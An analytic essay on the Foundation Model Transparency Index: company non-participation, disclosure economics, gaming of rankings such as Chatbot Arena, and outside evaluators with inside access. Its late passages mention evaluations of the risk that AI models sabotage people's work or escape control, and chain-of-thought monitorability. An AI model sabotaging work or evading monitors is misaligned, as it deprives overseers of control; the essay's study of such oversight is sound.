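A company that expects a bad score may prefer not to be scored. The index team contacted 23 companies in 2025. Seven submitted reports, half as many as the year before, and ten received no score. Wan and colleagues name nine of the ten: Zhipu AI, Stability AI, 01.AI, Adobe, Apple, Baidu, Cohere, Microsoft and Nvidia. Microsoft and Stability AI had submitted reports in 2024 and scored near the average. Cohere scored near the average in 2023 and has declined to take part since.

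Leaving out companies that don't participate makes the industry look better if they are less open than the rest. The six companies that the team scored without reports from the companies themselves averaged 25. If the ten unscored companies had also averaged 25, the average for all 23 would have been about 34 instead of 41.

Economic theory suggests that staying silent shouldn't help a company. In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately argued that buyers will treat silence as bad news, so every seller with something better than the worst news will disclose it. Suppose companies' quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, each company knows its own quality, and companies can stay silent but can't lie. If nobody discloses anything, buyers assume that each company has the average quality, 50. Every company above 50 then gains by disclosing. The companies that remain silent now average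 25, so those above 25 disclose too. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only a company with a quality of 0 has no reason to disclose.

Now suppose that disclosure costs a company the equivalent of 20 points of quality. At first, only companies above 70 gain by disclosing, because 70 − 20 = 50. The process continues, but it stops early:

| Step | Silent companies, no cost | Their average | Silent companies, cost of 20 | Their average |
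|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Everyone | 50 | Everyone | 50 |
| 1 | Below 50 | 25 | Below 70 | 35 |
| 2 | Below 25 | 12.5 | Below 55 | 27.5 |
| 3 | Below 12.5 | 6.25 | Below 47.5 | 23.75 |
| End | Almost none | 0 | Below 40 | 20 |

The process ends at the quality *t* where a company does equally well either way. If it discloses, it gets *t* minus the cost, *c*. If it stays silent, buyers assume the average of everyone below it, which is *t*/2:

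t − c = t/2, so t = 2c

If disclosure costs 20, every company below 40 stays silent. Buyers value them all at 20, which greatly benefits the worst ones.

AI developers can face large costs, such as lawsuits over their training data. The argument also depends on buyers being suspicious enough of silence. In laboratory experiments by Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin (2021), people who received no information were not sceptical enough of the silence, so participants with bad news often withheld it.

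Two further assumptions are doubtful. The first is that buyers know that a company has the information. If they don't, the company can withhold a figure by claiming not to have it. The second is that buyers agree on what counts as good news. A researcher may be pleased to learn that a model was trained on a large collection of books, while the people who wrote those books may consider legal action.

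An index can at least show more clearly which companies declined. The 2025 ranking includes only the 13 scored companies, so a reader of the chart won't see that Microsoft, Apple and Nvidia declined. The chart could easily list them as "declined" below the scored companies.

### Whether companies are gaming the index

IBM is the obvious company to suspect of raising its score without informing anyone, because it scored 95 and followed the index team's sample answers so closely. It may have just been filling in the form, but the samples may also have worked as intended, by getting a company to give complete answers instead of links to other documents. For the indicator on risk evaluation, IBM wrote out its scores on seven kinds of harm, from 0.81 for leaking personal information to 0.87 for deception, where higher is better. A reader can compare those scores with the next version's, and would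 learn no more from them if IBM had used its own layout.

The content of IBM's answers is better evidence than their format of whether it disclosed real information. Its figure for computing power is consistent with the model's size and training data, which would be unlikely if IBM were writing answers only to earn points. IBM probably put real information into a standard format, although it also earned points for hardware figures that are inconsistent with each other.

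EleutherAI predicted that companies would win by hiring many full-time employees to write documentation for each item on the checklist, without having to discuss any of it seriously. Wan and colleagues report that companies developed internal processes for the 2024 edition, so the index has created work, but there are no figures on how many people companies hired for it. In the 2025 edition, Wan and colleagues thank seven people at Google, four at IBM and two at AI21 Labs for engaging with the index. Google scored 41 and AI21 Labs scored 66. Other employees may have helped too, but the largest team doesn't seem to get the highest score.

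Several companies also ignored very easy points. Nine earned a point for disclosing which agent protocols their models support, some just by naming the protocols, but OpenAI, Meta, Midjourney and xAI didn't. A company determined to game the index would be unlikely to skip that point. In 2024, companies also improved on harder indicators, such as computing power, where the average rose from 17% to 51%. The rise for data labour, from 17% to 50%, is less impressive, because much of it came from companies saying that they used no outside workers. Without those companies, the average would have been 36%.

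The evidence suggests indifference more than widespread gaming. Most companies seem willing to accept a mediocre score, probably because few customers punish them for it. If governments or large buyers required a minimum score, companies would have much more reason to game the index, and the current evidence would be of little use in predicting their behavior.

### Earlier rankings

American law schools had strong incentives to raise their rank in *U.S. News & World Report*, because applicants paid attention to it. Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, in *Engines of Anxiety* (2016), describe how some schools moved applicants with lower test scores into part-time programmes, because the ranking counted only full-time students. Some also raised their employment rates by giving temporary jobs to their own unemployed graduates. The University of Illinois reported false figures, including a median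 admissions test score of 168 for a class whose real median was 163, and the American Bar Association fined it $250,000.

Yale's law school stopped cooperating with the *U.S. News* ranking in 2022, and dozens of others followed. *U.S. News* ranked them anyway, using data that the American Bar Association requires schools to publish. AI companies that decline to take part in an index are harder to score because no comparable public dataset exists for them.

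The World Bank's Doing Business index ranked about 190 countries by how easy their regulations made it to run a business. Mary Hallward-Driemeier and Lant Pritchett (2015) compared the index's figures for how long legal procedures should take with the times firms reported in the bank's own surveys. The official times were a poor guide to firms' experience. A government could therefore improve its rank by changing the rules on paper while businesses waited just as long for a permit.

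The bank also had trouble protecting the index from its own staff. It found that improper changes to the data had put China 78th in the 2018 edition instead of 85th. Outside investigators later reported that senior leaders had pressed staff to improve China's position, though one of those leaders disputed this. The bank ended the index in 2021. Ranking makers therefore need safeguards as well. Kevin Klyman, who helped lead the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, took a job at Google that October. Wan and colleagues say they had finalised the scores before then, he did no more work on the project, and another leader of the index reviewed his contributions.

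The closest precedent in AI is Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard on which people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some developers could test many private versions of a model and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4, and another 16 on the leaderboard for images.

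Choosing the best of several results raises a score even when the models are identical. The researchers submitted two copies of the same model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the gap could easily be due to chance. With errors of that size, the best of 27 identical copies would be expected to score about 20 points too high. The advantage is larger when the variants differ, as real ones do. Two versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine other models between them.

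The size of the gain in the researchers' simulation is less clear. In one place the paper gives it as about 100 points from testing ten variants, and in another as about 50 points from testing 20. But the experiment with identical models doesn't depend on the simulation. The researchers disclose that most of them also worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

Singh and colleagues also measured the effect of training on Arena data. When they raised its share of a model's training mixture from zero to 70%, the model's win rate in comparisons on a similar test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the model improved little on other tasks.

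A transparency index also lets companies try again, since they see their marks and can revise their answers. But a company usually has to publish something new to earn the point, so the extra attempts do less harm than on Chatbot Arena, where failed attempts were not published.

### Making gaming harder

Stricter scoring rules can reduce vague answers, but they also take points away from companies that disclose something useful in the wrong form, as OpenAI did when it described its research credits but not how it chose among applicants. Companies will also tailor their answers more closely to the rules as the rules become more exact.

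Rotating some of the indicators would make it harder for companies to prepare for them. An index could keep 70 permanent indicators and choose another 30 each year, announcing them only after companies had submitted their first reports. If a company earned 80% of the permanent points but only 40% of equally difficult new ones, it had probably prepared for the checklist. However, trends would be clear only for the permanent indicators, a milder version of the problem that the 2025 revision caused.

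*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* leaves the choice of test to developers, partly to reduce gaming, since a developer can't train its model for a test that nobody has named. But a developer can still run several tests and report the most flattering one, which is close to what happened on Chatbot Arena. Requiring developers to list every test they ran would help if someone could check the list.

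Random audits could catch false answers. If ten of a company's 100 answers are false and an auditor checks ten at random against internal records, the chance of finding at least one false answer is about 67%. But companies would have to give the auditor access to those records, and audits won't do much about answers that are true but useless.

False answers also need to carry a penalty. If a company gains $1 million in sales from a false answer and has a 5% chance of getting caught, it would still gain on average unless the penalty were more than $20 million. The makers of an index can't fine anybody, so the penalty would have to come from a regulator, a court or a contract with a large buyer.

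Penalties for false statements can reduce voluntary disclosure, because a company can avoid them by saying nothing. If the legal risk raises the cost of disclosure in the earlier example from 20 to 30, all companies below 60 will stay silent, rather than only those below 40. Penalties therefore work best alongside a legal duty to answer.

Some companies also say that an answer would reveal a trade secret. Cofone and Strandburg (2026) warn in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* that organisations can use such claims to hide bias or poor work. They give the same warning about claims that disclosure would help people game an algorithm, for example by tailoring a loan application to it.

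They propose disclosure in stages. An organisation would first publish its system's error rates, including any differences between groups. A competitor could learn little from these. If the errors looked suspicious, the organisation would have to explain them or disclose more. This is sensible for a system that rejects loan applicants, but harder to apply to a general-purpose model, which has no single error rate. It also requires someone with the authority to demand the next stage.

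### Evaluators with inside access

An outside evaluator working inside a company can check claims that the public can't. METR, a non-profit evaluator, tried a limited version of this in 2025, when Anthropic let it review a report on the risk that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models would sabotage people's work. METR saw redacted and unredacted drafts and obtained further unpublished evidence. Both the report and the review changed as a result.

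In 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's argument about the risks of its models automating AI research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists evidence that included five passages Anthropic had removed from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion. It published its original and updated reviews and said it expected Anthropic to change the public report. An index that only checked whether the company had published a risk assessment would have missed the problem.

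Anthropic and OpenAI both expanded this kind of access in late 2026. Their terms appear in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026):

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each organisation |
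| Publication | Anthropic has no veto over METR's reports | Assessors publish independently |
| Limits | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |

Anthropic compares the METR staff to examiners who work inside a bank. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. Even METR may not see everything about a model's architecture. Anthropic says it would "generally seek" to share such details if they were highly relevant to a risk assessment, but it worries about leaks.

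Some redactions are reasonable because they can keep a security weakness or a valuable training method from being revealed. They do the most damage when readers can't tell whether the missing text matters. METR handled this well in its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5. Lucas Sato of METR listed the kinds of material removed, including longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and said that none of the redactions had affected METR's conclusions or tone. He also said that METR hadn't intended the evaluation as robust formal oversight. Readers still have to trust METR, but that is better than having to trust OpenAI's description of its own model.

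Delaying a report could matter more than redacting it. If OpenAI asked for a three-month delay, businesses might build products on the model before they read about its problems. The agreed scope matters too, because a company could welcome tests of its monitoring while refusing access to its training data. This would resemble choosing a favourable flagship model, except that the result would be published under an outsider's name.

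Evaluators also have reasons to stay on good terms with the companies. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says that METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, although companies have given it access and free use of their models. Refusing payment removes one conflict of interest, but METR still needs access. It evaluated DeepSeek's models and Alibaba's Qwen models without the companies' involvement, but evaluated OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in partnership with those companies. If Anthropic ended its partnership, METR couldn't do the same work from outside.

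Inside access is expensive and creates security risks. In August 2026 METR reported about $71 million in funding commitments over six months for all its projects, and few organisations could raise that much. Every evaluator with access to a company's secrets also gives attackers another target. METR disclosed two security incidents earlier in the year, in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

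Embedded evaluators are therefore unlikely to replace an index that covers a dozen companies. They could make its answers more reliable by checking a few at each company, ideally ones chosen by the index team rather than the company. They may also find facts that no checklist covers. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi wrote that Anthropic's August 2026 report contained a lot of new and sometimes alarming information that the company didn't have to disclose. His generally favourable view was conditional on Anthropic not silently leaving out the worst of it, which outside readers can't check.
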